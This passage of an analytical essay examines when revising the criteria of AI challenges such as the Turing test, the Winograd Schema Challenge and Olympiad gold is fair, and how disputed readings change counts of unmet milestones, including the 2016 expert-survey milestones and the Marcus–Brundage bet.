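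The complaint about AlphaStar was easier to answer because the critics could say what they wanted changed. Once the program had to use a camera view and act more slowly, they had to accept the result or think of a new objection. Hiding the questions or scoring them in pairs could likewise answer some complaints about the Winograd sentences. But someone who thinks a machine can resolve pronouns without common sense has no reason to change their mind when it resolves more of them.

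In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find "brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. A year later the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence just because it had passed. By 2022 they had concluded that they would not.

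Kocijan and colleagues blame their own assumption that a machine would have to solve the sentences the way people seem to. The collection was also too narrow to represent common sense in general, with almost nothing about ethical choices or about what one person believes another person knows. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the outcome to that of the Turing test, which the challenge was supposed to replace, because machines could exploit weaknesses in both without showing the intelligence people had in mind.

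The date the challenge was met, November 2019, is therefore fairly secure, though the test sentences were public. Its designers doubted that models from 2022 and earlier had common sense, saying that these models often gave nonsensical answers to ordinary questions. Later models may deserve a better verdict, but it would need evidence other than these sentences.

The designers considered asking programs to explain their answers, as some colleagues suggested in 2013, but decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that with this requirement, programs would have taken longer to beat the challenge, but the results would have been hard to judge.

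## When is changing the criteria fair?

The designers of the Winograd challenge accepted that machines had beaten it but doubted that those machines had common sense. Their response may be an honest admission that the test was poor, or it may reflect the familiar habit of deciding, once a machine acquires a skill, that the skill never needed intelligence.

### The complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts

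In *Machines Who Think*, the writer Pamela McCorduck described what people now call the "AI effect", in which people stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine can solve it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar remark around 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler wrote in his CV that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation describes a research field that gets no credit for its successes, whereas Tesler was talking about people who think intelligence makes humans unique and who therefore need another name for anything a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

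Chess is a standard example of people changing the criteria after a machine meets them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less to them. The article cites the muted response to GPT-4.5 passing a Turing test in 2025 as another example.

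The indifference in 2025 is weaker evidence than it seems that people had just raised their standards, because they may have stopped trusting the Turing test years earlier. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025), accepted three months before the GPT-4.5 result, had already observed that reports of programs passing the test had little effect.

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI already has general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument, that when we assess other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" but infer intelligence from what they say and do. They want to assess machines the same way. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four worked on the comment, they sort the evidence into three levels. The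 lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal olympiad performance, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. Requiring the third would mean denying general intelligence to nearly all people as well.

Chen and colleagues mainly object that critics hold machines to a standard they don't apply to people. This differs somewhat from McCorduck's complaint, because a critic could apply that double standard for decades without ever changing a definition.

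The vocabulary has changed as well. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, argues that marketing stretched "AI" to cover techniques such as neural networks, so people needed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for something more ambitious. Using a new name for a harder goal can be honest, because it leaves the old goal unchanged. But the post adds that people often use AGI to mean superintelligence, which makes it hard to tell which goal a claim is about.

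### The reply that a test is only a stand-in

Suppose a school tests whether children can read by asking them to read a page aloud. If a child turns out to have memorised the page, the test was faulty, and nobody would think it unfair to try another page. Critics of AI tests often believe they are in the same position as the school, because they wanted to test for an ability and a machine passed without it.

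Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a case of this kind against the Turing test in their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. They argued that to win the game, a machine must hide everything it does better than people and constantly manage the impression it makes, which would make it an "artificial con artist". They compared the goal to early attempts at flight, when inventors copied feathers and flapping wings. Progress came when engineers worked on lift and control as separate problems, and no aircraft has ever flown enough like a bird to be mistaken for one.

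Hayes and Ford shared part of McCorduck's complaint. They thought the Turing test led AI researchers to disown useful work, because a camera or an expert system could never pass as human. So someone can believe both that people belittle what machines do and that the Turing test is a bad measure of it.

The program that won the first Loebner contest, in 1991, had "whimsical conversation" as its chosen topic, so its nonsense was in character, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. The same program won again in 1992. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, called this way of excusing nonsense "PARRY's finesse", after the program that imitated a person with paranoia. He compared the contest to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year. Somebody wins with springs on his shoes, and everyone else then builds bigger springs, because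 a year is too short to invent the wing.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that tests borrowed from people may mislead when used on AI, because skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar ones in people but may not in AI. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a sum about picking kiwis to which researchers added an irrelevant detail, that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models that Apple's researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on sums altered in this way. Later models may cope better, but Mitchell's objection is not limited to such sums. In the abstract of her December 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, she partly blames AI researchers for neglecting the careful methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

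### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they study constructs, which are qualities such as personality or reasoning that they cannot measure directly, as they can height. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. This depends partly on whether the questions cover all the important aspects of the construct, and partly on whether the scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with those from tests of different things (discriminant validity).

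*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these ideas with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, a score is x = λθ + ε, where θ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and ε is the error, which covers everything else, such as luck or an oddly worded question. Suppose that, for people, λ is 0.9 on one mathematics test and 0.8 on another. If the scores and the ability all have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If, for machines, λ is still 0.9 on the first test but only 0.2 on the second, the correlation falls to 0.18, even though the questions are the same.

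The numbers are invented, but they show how a test can be valid for people and not for machines. An Olympiad paper may be an excellent way to find gifted students, but researchers have to test models on other kinds of mathematics to learn whether a model's score on the paper predicts how well it does on them.

### What the Turing test measures

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. More precisely, they think it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or how much it differs from the interrogator's idea of a machine.

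The results in "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" suggest that the test is a poor measure of intelligence. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, which can answer far more questions. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing its manner without making it more intelligent. Knowledge can even count against a witness. At the 1991 Loebner contest, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human witness, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

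Someone who still thinks a pass shows intelligence has a decent answer to most of this. Shieber explains that Turing's argument makes passing a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one. *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, written for The Conversation before the 2025 result, similarly said that a pass is good evidence that a system is intelligent, but a failure is not good evidence that it isn't. On this view, GPT-4o's low score is uninformative, and the persona prompt only helped GPT-4.5 show what it could do. A machine that passed without being intelligent would undermine this view. ELIZA did not pass, and people disagree about whether GPT-4.5 is such a machine.

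The humanlikeness reading also predates the GPT-4.5 result. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that questions about unconscious associations could expose any computer that had not experienced the world as people do. French thought this made a rigorous Turing test extremely hard. GPT-4.5 passed with interrogators who mostly made small talk, so its success does not refute that claim. Cameron Jones also had doubts before the GPT-4.5 experiment, telling Communications of the ACM that people have "a really poor understanding" of intelligence even in humans.

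### Four checks on a revision

People sometimes move the goalposts, but tests are also sometimes faulty. Four questions help to tell a fair revision from an excuse.

An objection raised before a machine succeeded cannot be a reaction to the result. But Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass the Turing test and what a pass would mean, so almost any complaint has a precedent. The critic should therefore name a specific fault, and people who trusted the test until a machine passed it can't excuse themselves with somebody else's warning. A late objection may still be right, but it needs strong evidence. Although critics noticed only after Microsoft's announcement that about half of its Chinese test sentences were originally written in English, they could show from Microsoft's own data that this mattered.

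**Would people still pass the new version?** The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean inflating human performance until it sets an unrealistic standard for other candidates. The best protection is to give the revised test to the kind of people the original challenge was meant to compare AI with, such as gold medallists for the Olympiad and ordinary adults for the Turing test. This matters most when testers go looking for failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make, so a determined tester will probably find some of these errors, just as an equally determined search would find false memories and biases in people.

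Hayes and Ford objected that half of humanity would fail the Turing test, because one of the two witnesses has to lose. This is true of any single game between two people, but over many games an average person would win about half, which is the rate Jones and Bergen required of a machine.

**Did the new rule exist before the next attempt?** If so, developers know what they have to do, and critics can't adjust the rule again after seeing the result. But a rule set in advance can still be a bad one. Before the 1991 contest, the Loebner committee banned "trickery or guile" from the judges' questions. Shieber, who was a referee, recalls debates over whether someone could naturally ask a stranger on a plane if there were dogs in Washington. When he asked the winner, Joseph Weintraub, how to unmask the winning program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it,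 which the rules did not allow.

**Does the old result stay on the record?** The newspaper with the crossword prize can ban web searches next year, but if its old wording allowed them, it still owes this year's program the money. This is the most important of the four questions. People often go from saying that a machine's success proved less than they hoped to saying that the machine didn't succeed, which is a different claim. The Winograd designers kept the two claims separate. Recording the conditions beside each result addresses the concern that a list of wins on bad tests makes AI look better than it is.

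A revision that does well on all four is a fair new challenge, but it does not cancel a success under the old rules. A critic who wants to overturn that success has to show that the machine did not meet those rules.

### The same checks on loosening

People who relax a condition should answer the same questions. Yudkowsky does well on them because he publicly set aside the Grand Challenge's open-source condition years before any AI reached a gold-level score, and the challenge itself remained unmet. The condition also has no equivalent for students.

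The Loebner committee also loosened its rules in advance. It knew that no program of 1991 could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited the topics and the style of questioning. That was reasonable for a contest with its own name. But it was misleading for Weintraub to advertise the winning program as the "first to pass the Turing Test", because the program had won only under the relaxed rules.

"Gold-medal level" became "gold medal" in much the same way. "Gold-medal level" means that a score reached the cut-off for gold. Shortening it to "gold medal" carelessly omits the condition that the winner be a contestant. Nobody had argued beforehand that this condition was pointless, and a reader of the headline would not know it was missing.

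A commenter at Daily Nous, signing as Daniel Story, accuses the Nature comment itself of loosening its criteria. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as being able to do nearly every mental task a person can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as human bias. They have a good reason to leave out movement, because Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. But Story has a point about the wording, because if physical tasks don't count, the definition should exclude them from the start.

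### The 2014, 2025 and Olympiad cases

The table applies the questions to six changes that people have asked for or made.

| Change | Fault raised earlier? | Would people still pass? | Rule set before the next attempt? | Old result kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman: bar characters that excuse odd answers | Yes, by 1994 | Yes, most adults | No general rule | Yes, if the judges' decisions stand |
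| GPT-4.5: allow 15 minutes | Yes, by 2014 | Probably, though nobody ran games between two people | Yes, preregistered | Yes |
| GPT-4.5: remove the persona prompt | Yes, about earlier personas | Probably, since the human witnesses had no coaching | Not for a later model | Yes, if the entry lists the prompt |
| 2025 Olympiad: require marking by the students' coordinators | Yes, on 28 June 2025 | Yes | Proposed, but not binding | Yes, if the proofs stand |
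| 2025 Olympiad: require the hardest problem too | Only as a separate forecast | Probably not most gold medallists | Not as a condition for gold | No, if it cancels the 35 points |
| 2025 Olympiad: call a gold-level score a medal | No | No, the IMO gives medals only to contestants | No | No, the new wording hides the condition |

It would be unfair to accuse the critics of 2014 of giving up on the Turing test because GPT-4.5 passed it, since they had raised their doubts ten years earlier. Shieber had described Eugene's main trick twenty years before the 2014 announcement, and French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, had urged researchers to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. After the announcement, about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, and many of them wanted to retire the test. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring On the Turing Decathlon*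 calls their doubts a "quiet undercurrent" that Eugene brought to the surface.

The 2014 organisers were less fair when they loosened their own criteria, because readers of the announcement could not tell that unsure judges had been counted in the machine's favour.

The longer games with GPT-4.5 are a good example of how to tighten a test. Jones and Bergen accepted that five minutes might be too short, preregistered a 15-minute version, and let the earlier result stand. Requiring expert interrogators and two-hour interviews would also have a respectable precedent, because the Kurzweil–Kapor wager has included long interviews since 2002. But before anyone held a machine to that standard, they would need to know how often such experts correctly judge real people to be human.

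The Olympiad critics' objections about marking are their strongest, and stronger than those about difficulty, which are their weakest. Myers and Buzzard wrote down their conditions before the contest, and every student already meets their condition about coordinators. Critics demanded a harder problem after the results, and most of the human gold medallists would probably have lost their medals under that requirement.

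### Where the checks give no answer

The checks work only if people know what the old rule was. Nobody had set a limit on computing power for the 2025 Olympiad, so a limit proposed afterwards could be a clarification or a new condition. Asking whether people would still pass doesn't help decide which it is, because a limit on computing power wouldn't apply to human contestants.

They also assume that somebody can change the rules. Nobody has authority over the Turing test, and Myers and Buzzard could not impose rules on OpenAI or Google. Even an official judge may lack clear criteria. Scientific American reports that, under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, which the company defines as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". The panel still has to decide what "most" means and which work counts.

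A test can also get harder without anyone revising it, because people may get better at spotting chatbots as they learn how chatbots write. Hayes and Ford noticed that judges at the Loebner contest caught some programs as soon as they resembled ELIZA, which had once seemed quite human. The pass mark can stay at 50% while the interrogators improve, so there is no decision to which the checks can be applied.

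Some proposals assess something other than what the Turing test assesses. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in Science that proposes evaluating whether an AI suits its role, whether it empowers the people who use it, and whether society benefits. These may be better criteria, but an AI that does badly on them has not failed the Turing test, and it makes little sense to ask whether a person would meet them.

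The deepest disagreement is over whether behaviour can ever be enough to show intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI to stage magic, which we know is a trick, however good, because we know the method. He would reject any score on a conversation test, so he has not changed his criteria. A less absolute comment at Daily Nous, signed by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, points out that a large enough table of stored answers could hold a conversation without being intelligent, and concludes that it is fair to count how a system produced its answers as evidence. On the other side, *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that without an accepted definition of human intelligence, people will end up judging machines by the tasks they can do. Deciding whether a revision was fair cannot settle this disagreement, because Feser and Maudlin could accept the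 Turing test's rules and every pass, and still deny that passing shows intelligence.

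## How much do the criteria change the count of unmet challenges?

The more challenges are disputed, the more two people's totals of unmet challenges can differ. The way people keep the list can also distort the total, even when every verdict is sound.

### The range of possible counts

Suppose that, in a list of N declared challenges, U are unmet by AI on every defensible reading and D are disputed. The unmet share then ranges from U/N, if all the disputed challenges count as met, to (U + D)/N, if none do.

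With three of 20 challenges unmet on every reading and four disputed, the unmet share is between 15% (3/20) and 35% (7/20). A strict count lists all seven as unmet, but four of them depend on disputed rules, so the list is not a reliable guide to what AI cannot do.

This problem grows as AI improves. Suppose the list once had ten challenges that were unmet on every reading, plus the same four disputed ones. The disputed challenges were then four of 14 unmet entries, or 29%. If AI meets the three that are still unmet on every reading and nobody settles the disputes, every entry left on the strict list will be disputed.

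A single success rate can hide a similar range. The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and through its 2026 edition it had recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives its success rate as 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Full credit would raise the rate to 67%, so 57% is the middle of a 19-point range. A partial hit may be a forecast that half came true rather than one whose wording is disputed, but the way it is counted affects the total in the same way.

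### Waiting times

The yearly rate at which challenges are met indicates how long they tend to last. A simple estimate of this rate is the number of challenges met divided by the total number of years all the challenges were open. The table shows this calculation for the Turing test, counting from 1950, and for Olympiad gold, counting from 2019, when researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge.

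| Reading | Turing test | Olympiad gold | Successes per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Met in 2014, after 64 years | Met in 2025, after 6 years | 2/70, or 2.9% |
| Middle | Met in 2025, after 75 years | Met in 2025, after 6 years | 2/81, or 2.5% |
| Strict | Open in 2026, after 76 years | Open in 2026, after 7 years | 0/83, or 0% |

Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test on the loose reading, but on the middle reading no system passed until GPT-4.5. A strict reader can still count the test as unmet because GPT-4.5's testers ran no games in which men imitated women, and can count Olympiad gold as unmet because the Grand Challenge requires an open-source system.

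Counting GPT-4.5 instead of Eugene Goostman as the first pass moves the date 11 years later but changes the estimated rate by less than half a percentage point. Rejecting a success altogether changes the rate more. Someone who accepts GPT-4.5 but considers the Olympiad challenge unmet counts one success in 82 years, which halves the middle estimate to 1.2%.

Statisticians call a wait that has not yet ended "censored". Leaving censored waits out makes challenges look easier than they are. Suppose people declared five challenges ten years ago, AI met one after three years and another after five, and three are still open. The two finished waits average four years. But the three open challenges add 30 years of waiting, so the estimate should be two successes in 38 years of waiting, or one per 19 years.

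All waits are censored under the strict reading, so its estimated rate is zero, but this does not mean that success is impossible. If success occurs at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years of waiting is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Here the bound is 3/83, or 3.6% a year, which is higher than both of the other estimates. If the true rate were 2/81, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no success in 83 years of waiting.

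The estimates with two successes are just as imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, two successes in 70 years are consistent with any rate from about 0.35% to 8% a year, or an average wait of 13 to nearly 290 years. Two cases are therefore too few to show that the three readings imply different rates of progress.

A constant rate is also a poor assumption. In 1950 nobody could have built a machine that passed the Turing test, and the chance of success was surely far higher in 2025. The test accounts for 64 of the 70 years in the loose estimate, while the Olympiad alone would give one success in six years, or 17% a year, so the average of the two is not a good estimate for either.

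### How a list can mislead

Even with every dispute settled, a list can exaggerate how long a challenge has gone unmet by giving a harder version the original's date. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, told Hoffmann that in 2014 he had proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which an AI would watch a film and answer questions about it, such as why a line was funny. In a bet he made in December 2024, the AI must also summarise the film without spoiling it or inventing anything. A list that dated the 2024 version to 2014 would show it as unmet for 12 years by 2026, instead of two.

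Counting the same challenge more than once raises the number of entries. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, which Fortune (2022) listed as understanding novels, following films, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Four of them reappear, with some changes, among the ten tasks of the 2024 bet. Adding the two lists gives 15 challenges but only 11 different tasks. Counting closely related challenges separately can also inflate AI's successes, if one new system meets several of them at once.

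Closed contests need different treatment from those still running. The Loebner Prize's silver medal went unclaimed for 25 years before the contest ended in 2019, and it would be a mistake to count the years since as further failure. The prize for the Winograd Schema Challenge also lapsed, but language models later met the challenge itself, so a careful list would record the prize as unclaimed and the challenge as met.

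The least visible distortion comes from checking only announced successes. If a list marks ten challenges as met and ten as unmet, with one mistake on each side, the unmet total happens to be right because the mistakes cancel out. Critics then check the announced successes and move the wrongly marked one to the unmet side. Nobody checks the unmet side for a missed success, so the list now shows 11 unmet challenges when the true number is ten. To avoid this, critics would have to examine at least a sample of the unmet entries just as closely.

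### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

The best list for testing these ideas comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues. They asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach milestones that included 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The 352 researchers who replied did not set the tasks, but each task has a date and a description, so it can serve as a declared challenge.

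Levermore (2023) judged that, as of February 2023, AI had reached ten of the milestones on the list and missed 22. The writer Scott Alexander also graded them, and *Through a Glass Darkly* presents his verdicts in two tables, one with the experts' 2016 forecasts and the other with forecasts from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The verdicts in the two tables differ from each other and from Levermore's.

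| Milestone | Levermore | Alexander, beside the 2016 forecasts | Alexander, beside the 2022 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Met | Met in 2021 | Unmet |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | Met | Met in 2022 | Unmet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Unmet | Met in 2023 | Met in 2023 |
| Total met, out of 32 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The columns disagree on more milestones than their similar totals suggest. Eight milestones count as met in all three columns, 21 count as unmet in all three, and the three in the table are disputed. The unmet share is therefore between 66% (21/32) and 75% (24/32).

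The verdicts on at least two more milestones depended on how people read the wording. One asked for a program that could write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm, when "given only" a specification and some examples. Language models had seen plenty of sorting algorithms in training. Levermore thought "given" referred to what the system receives in use, so the training data did not count, but a stricter reader could count it and say the models had been given too much.

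The other was to beat the best human players at StarCraft. Levermore at first counted this as a success because AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but then decided that "the best" should mean the very best. At the same time, he changed his verdict on whether an AI could explain its moves in a game, after trying ChatGPT on the task. These two changes among his 32 verdicts cancelled out, so his total stayed at ten.

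With Python and StarCraft added, five milestones are disputed, seven are met on every reading and 20 are unmet on every reading. The unmet share therefore ranges from 63% to 78%. Levermore was 90% confident that between seven and 15 milestones had been met, while these counts give a range of seven to 12.

### Feasible, or achieved in public?

The 2016 survey also set an unusual criterion for its milestones by asking when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible even if no lab has attempted it, but outsiders can see only the achievements that labs disclose. Levermore therefore counted public achievements and accepted that his total was probably too low.

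The definition also shifts the dates, because a task that a lab first demonstrates in February 2023 was already feasible at some point in the previous year. Levermore therefore compared what AI had done after six and a half years with what the experts had expected to be feasible after five and a half.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public", and described some of them differently. The new wording is easier to check and harder for a lab to satisfy. The change is sensible, but it means that experts in the two surveys were forecasting different events, so a forecast of 2025 in the earlier survey and 2027 in the later one would not show that they had become more pessimistic. By contrast, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions were identical to those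 of 2016 and 2022.

Repeating a survey's questions word for word can overstate the number of unmet challenges. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat human poker professionals, including a former champion. Alexander's three judges agreed that AI could by then play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 survey still included this milestone, to match the earlier survey, and the typical expert expected AI to reach it in 2027. Anyone who used the 2022 questions as a list of unmet challenges would have included several that AI had already met.

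### What the milestones imply about waiting times

The yearly rate is less uncertain when estimated from 32 milestones instead of two challenges. With Alexander's dates, and 2019 for StarCraft, the loosest reading gives 12 successes in a combined 204 years of waiting up to 2023, or 5.9% a year. The strictest gives seven in 213 years, or 3.3%. Moving from the loosest reading to the strictest nearly doubles the average wait, from 17 years to 30.

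Chance could produce even this gap. Twelve successes in 204 years are consistent with true rates from about 3% to 10% a year, and the strict estimate falls just inside that range. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats each success as a separate event, while Alexander reports that ChatGPT alone satisfied five new milestones.

Three of the milestones that AI had met were about answering questions: simple factual ones, open-ended factual ones, and ones with no definite answer. Counting them as one raises Levermore's unmet share from 22 of 32 (69%) to 22 of 30 (73%). But the survey also split some tasks that AI had not yet managed, with two milestones each for Atari games, writing songs and deciphering an unknown language. Merging each of those pairs as well gives 19 of 27 (70%), so the splitting in this list happens to affect the met and unmet counts about equally.

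These counts date from February 2023 and are badly out of date. In 2016 the typical expert gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, and in 2022 the typical forecast was 2037. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI has therefore met the milestone under Alexander's short description, which requires proofs of new theorems. Levermore labels the milestone "Prove and generate top theorems", and the Riemann proof doesn't show whether AI can generate such theorems, because Riemann stated the hypothesis himself in 1859.

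Progress has been slower on physical tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives robots a 12% success rate on real household tasks, so they probably still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans when the report came out.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus's bet of December 2024 is much more sensitive to how people read it. His opponent is Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

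Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose a panel of judges together and gave it "broad discretion". The panel decides whether a task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count as met even if no company has attempted it. This avoids treating neglected tasks as failures, but the judges will have to estimate what somebody could have built. The tasks also shouldn't need ten completely separate systems.

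On a strict reading, AI had met none of the ten challenges by September 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called OpenAI's new model impressive but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. At the start of 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) had forecast that no single system would solve more than four that year and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A later review, *2025 in AI predictions*, graded the forecast as correct but allowed that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task.

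Someone who reads the criteria loosely can reach a very different total by December 2026. The wording for novels and computer code includes "reliably", but the wording for films, obituaries and legal briefs does not. If one good example is enough, a model needs to write only one persuasive brief that cites real cases. Marcus told Hoffmann that with films, language models "might get it sort of right some of the time", which a generous enough judge would accept.

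The evidence is better for the task of mastering almost any new video game within hours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, far below the bet's limit. A strict reader can still object that these environments are not commercial video games and that the score depends heavily on the software around the model.

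| Task | Grounds for a loose pass | A strict reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Models sometimes answer well | Less reliable than an average viewer |
| Understand a new novel | Perhaps met by the end of 2025 | The wording requires reliable answers |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | One accurate, engaging example | Must match The New York Times |
| Master a new video game | GPT-6 Astra's results in new environments | Must handle almost any game |
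| Write legal briefs | One sound brief with real cases | One brief does not show the ability |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | The computer-checked Riemann proof is code | A proof is not ordinary software |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None | No suitable book |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | No suitable screenplay |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | The Riemann proof | Alpöge guided the work, and it may not be "paradigm-shifting" |
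| Turn written proofs into symbolic form | The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Must succeed on all 20 test papers |
| **Total met** | **8** | **0** |

The unmet share therefore runs from 20% to 100%. The loose reading gives Brundage exactly the number of tasks he needs, so he would lose if a judge accepted the other seven arguments but did not count a Lean proof as software. That reading also combines results from several models, which the panel might not allow. If each task required a published test or a checked result, one could argue that perhaps three have been met: video games, discoveries and written proofs.

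The range is much wider for the bet than for the survey's milestones because the bet's tasks are worded less precisely. Most of the survey's tasks name a human standard or a definite result, whereas the bet relies on words such as "engaging", "cogent" and "Pulitzer-caliber". The bettors probably preferred good judges to precise rules, but until the judges rule, anyone counting the tasks has to guess what they will decide.

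Some of the tasks may also be hard for people. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten as things one might expect of ordinary adults. After Marcus's September remark, a participant in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* doubted that most people would find the first four tasks as easy as Marcus expects.

### Twenty papers out of 20

The bet's mathematical task shows that a numerical pass mark can matter a great deal. Marcus and Brundage first asked for an AI that could turn "arbitrary" proofs from the literature into a form that a computer could verify. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they restricted the test to proofs that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. The restriction makes the task easier, but the pass mark is demanding and more precise than "arbitrary".

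A question on the prediction site Manifold uses the same description of the task but accepts an AI that can convert 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to the main preprint server in 2029. If each paper were an independent trial, a system that just met that criterion would have about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting 20 out of 20. A system would need to succeed on 96.6% of papers to have a 50% chance. The comparison is rough because the papers in the two tests would differ, but a list with one entry for "translating proofs into symbolic form" could easily mark it as met under one test and unmet under the other.

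The deadline is still a year away, so the bet is a censored case as well as a disputed one. In January 2025, before almost all the evidence in the table existed, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

### Keeping a list that others can recount

Every entry should begin with the full original text of the challenge, its date, and the name of whoever declared it. A short label isn't enough, as the labels for the theorem-proving milestone show. If somebody later changes the wording, the entry should keep the original in place and add the new version with its own date and a link to the original.

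Marcus and Brundage mark their amendments clearly but don't date them. For example, the obituaries must now match those in The New York Times, but a reader can't tell whether that rule was added a day or a year after the bet. They also left blank the number of pages of extra reading that a proof may require. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids confusion over versions by putting the date in the title of his reviews, such as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

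The entry should then give a separate resolution for each defensible reading, with the evidence and the date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does part of this. It grades well-known predictions against dated evidence that readers can look up, and it leaves open predictions out of the hit rate. By September 2026 it had settled five of 11 predictions and counted one as a hit, a hit rate of 20%. The hit was the Olympiad gold, based on Google's 35 points. Under the Grand Challenge's conditions the rate would be zero, but the ledger can't show that because it gives only one verdict per prediction.

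A better layout gives each reading its own row, as in these examples.

| Challenge | Declared | Reading | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 1950 | More than 30% of judges fail to identify the machine, counting "unsure" | Met on 7 June 2014 |
| Turing test | 1950 | Win rate of at least 50% in five-minute games, with a persona prompt | Met in March 2025 |
| Turing test | 1950 | Interrogators wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman | Open in December 2026 |
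| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | 2002 | Two-hour interviews under the wager's rules | Open, with a deadline in 2029 |
| Loebner silver medal | 1994 | Half the jury convinced | Lapsed after 2019, never won |
| Olympiad gold | 2019 | Correct proofs worth a gold-level score, from any system | Met on 19 July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | 2019 | Lean proofs from an open system released before the contest | Open in December 2026 |

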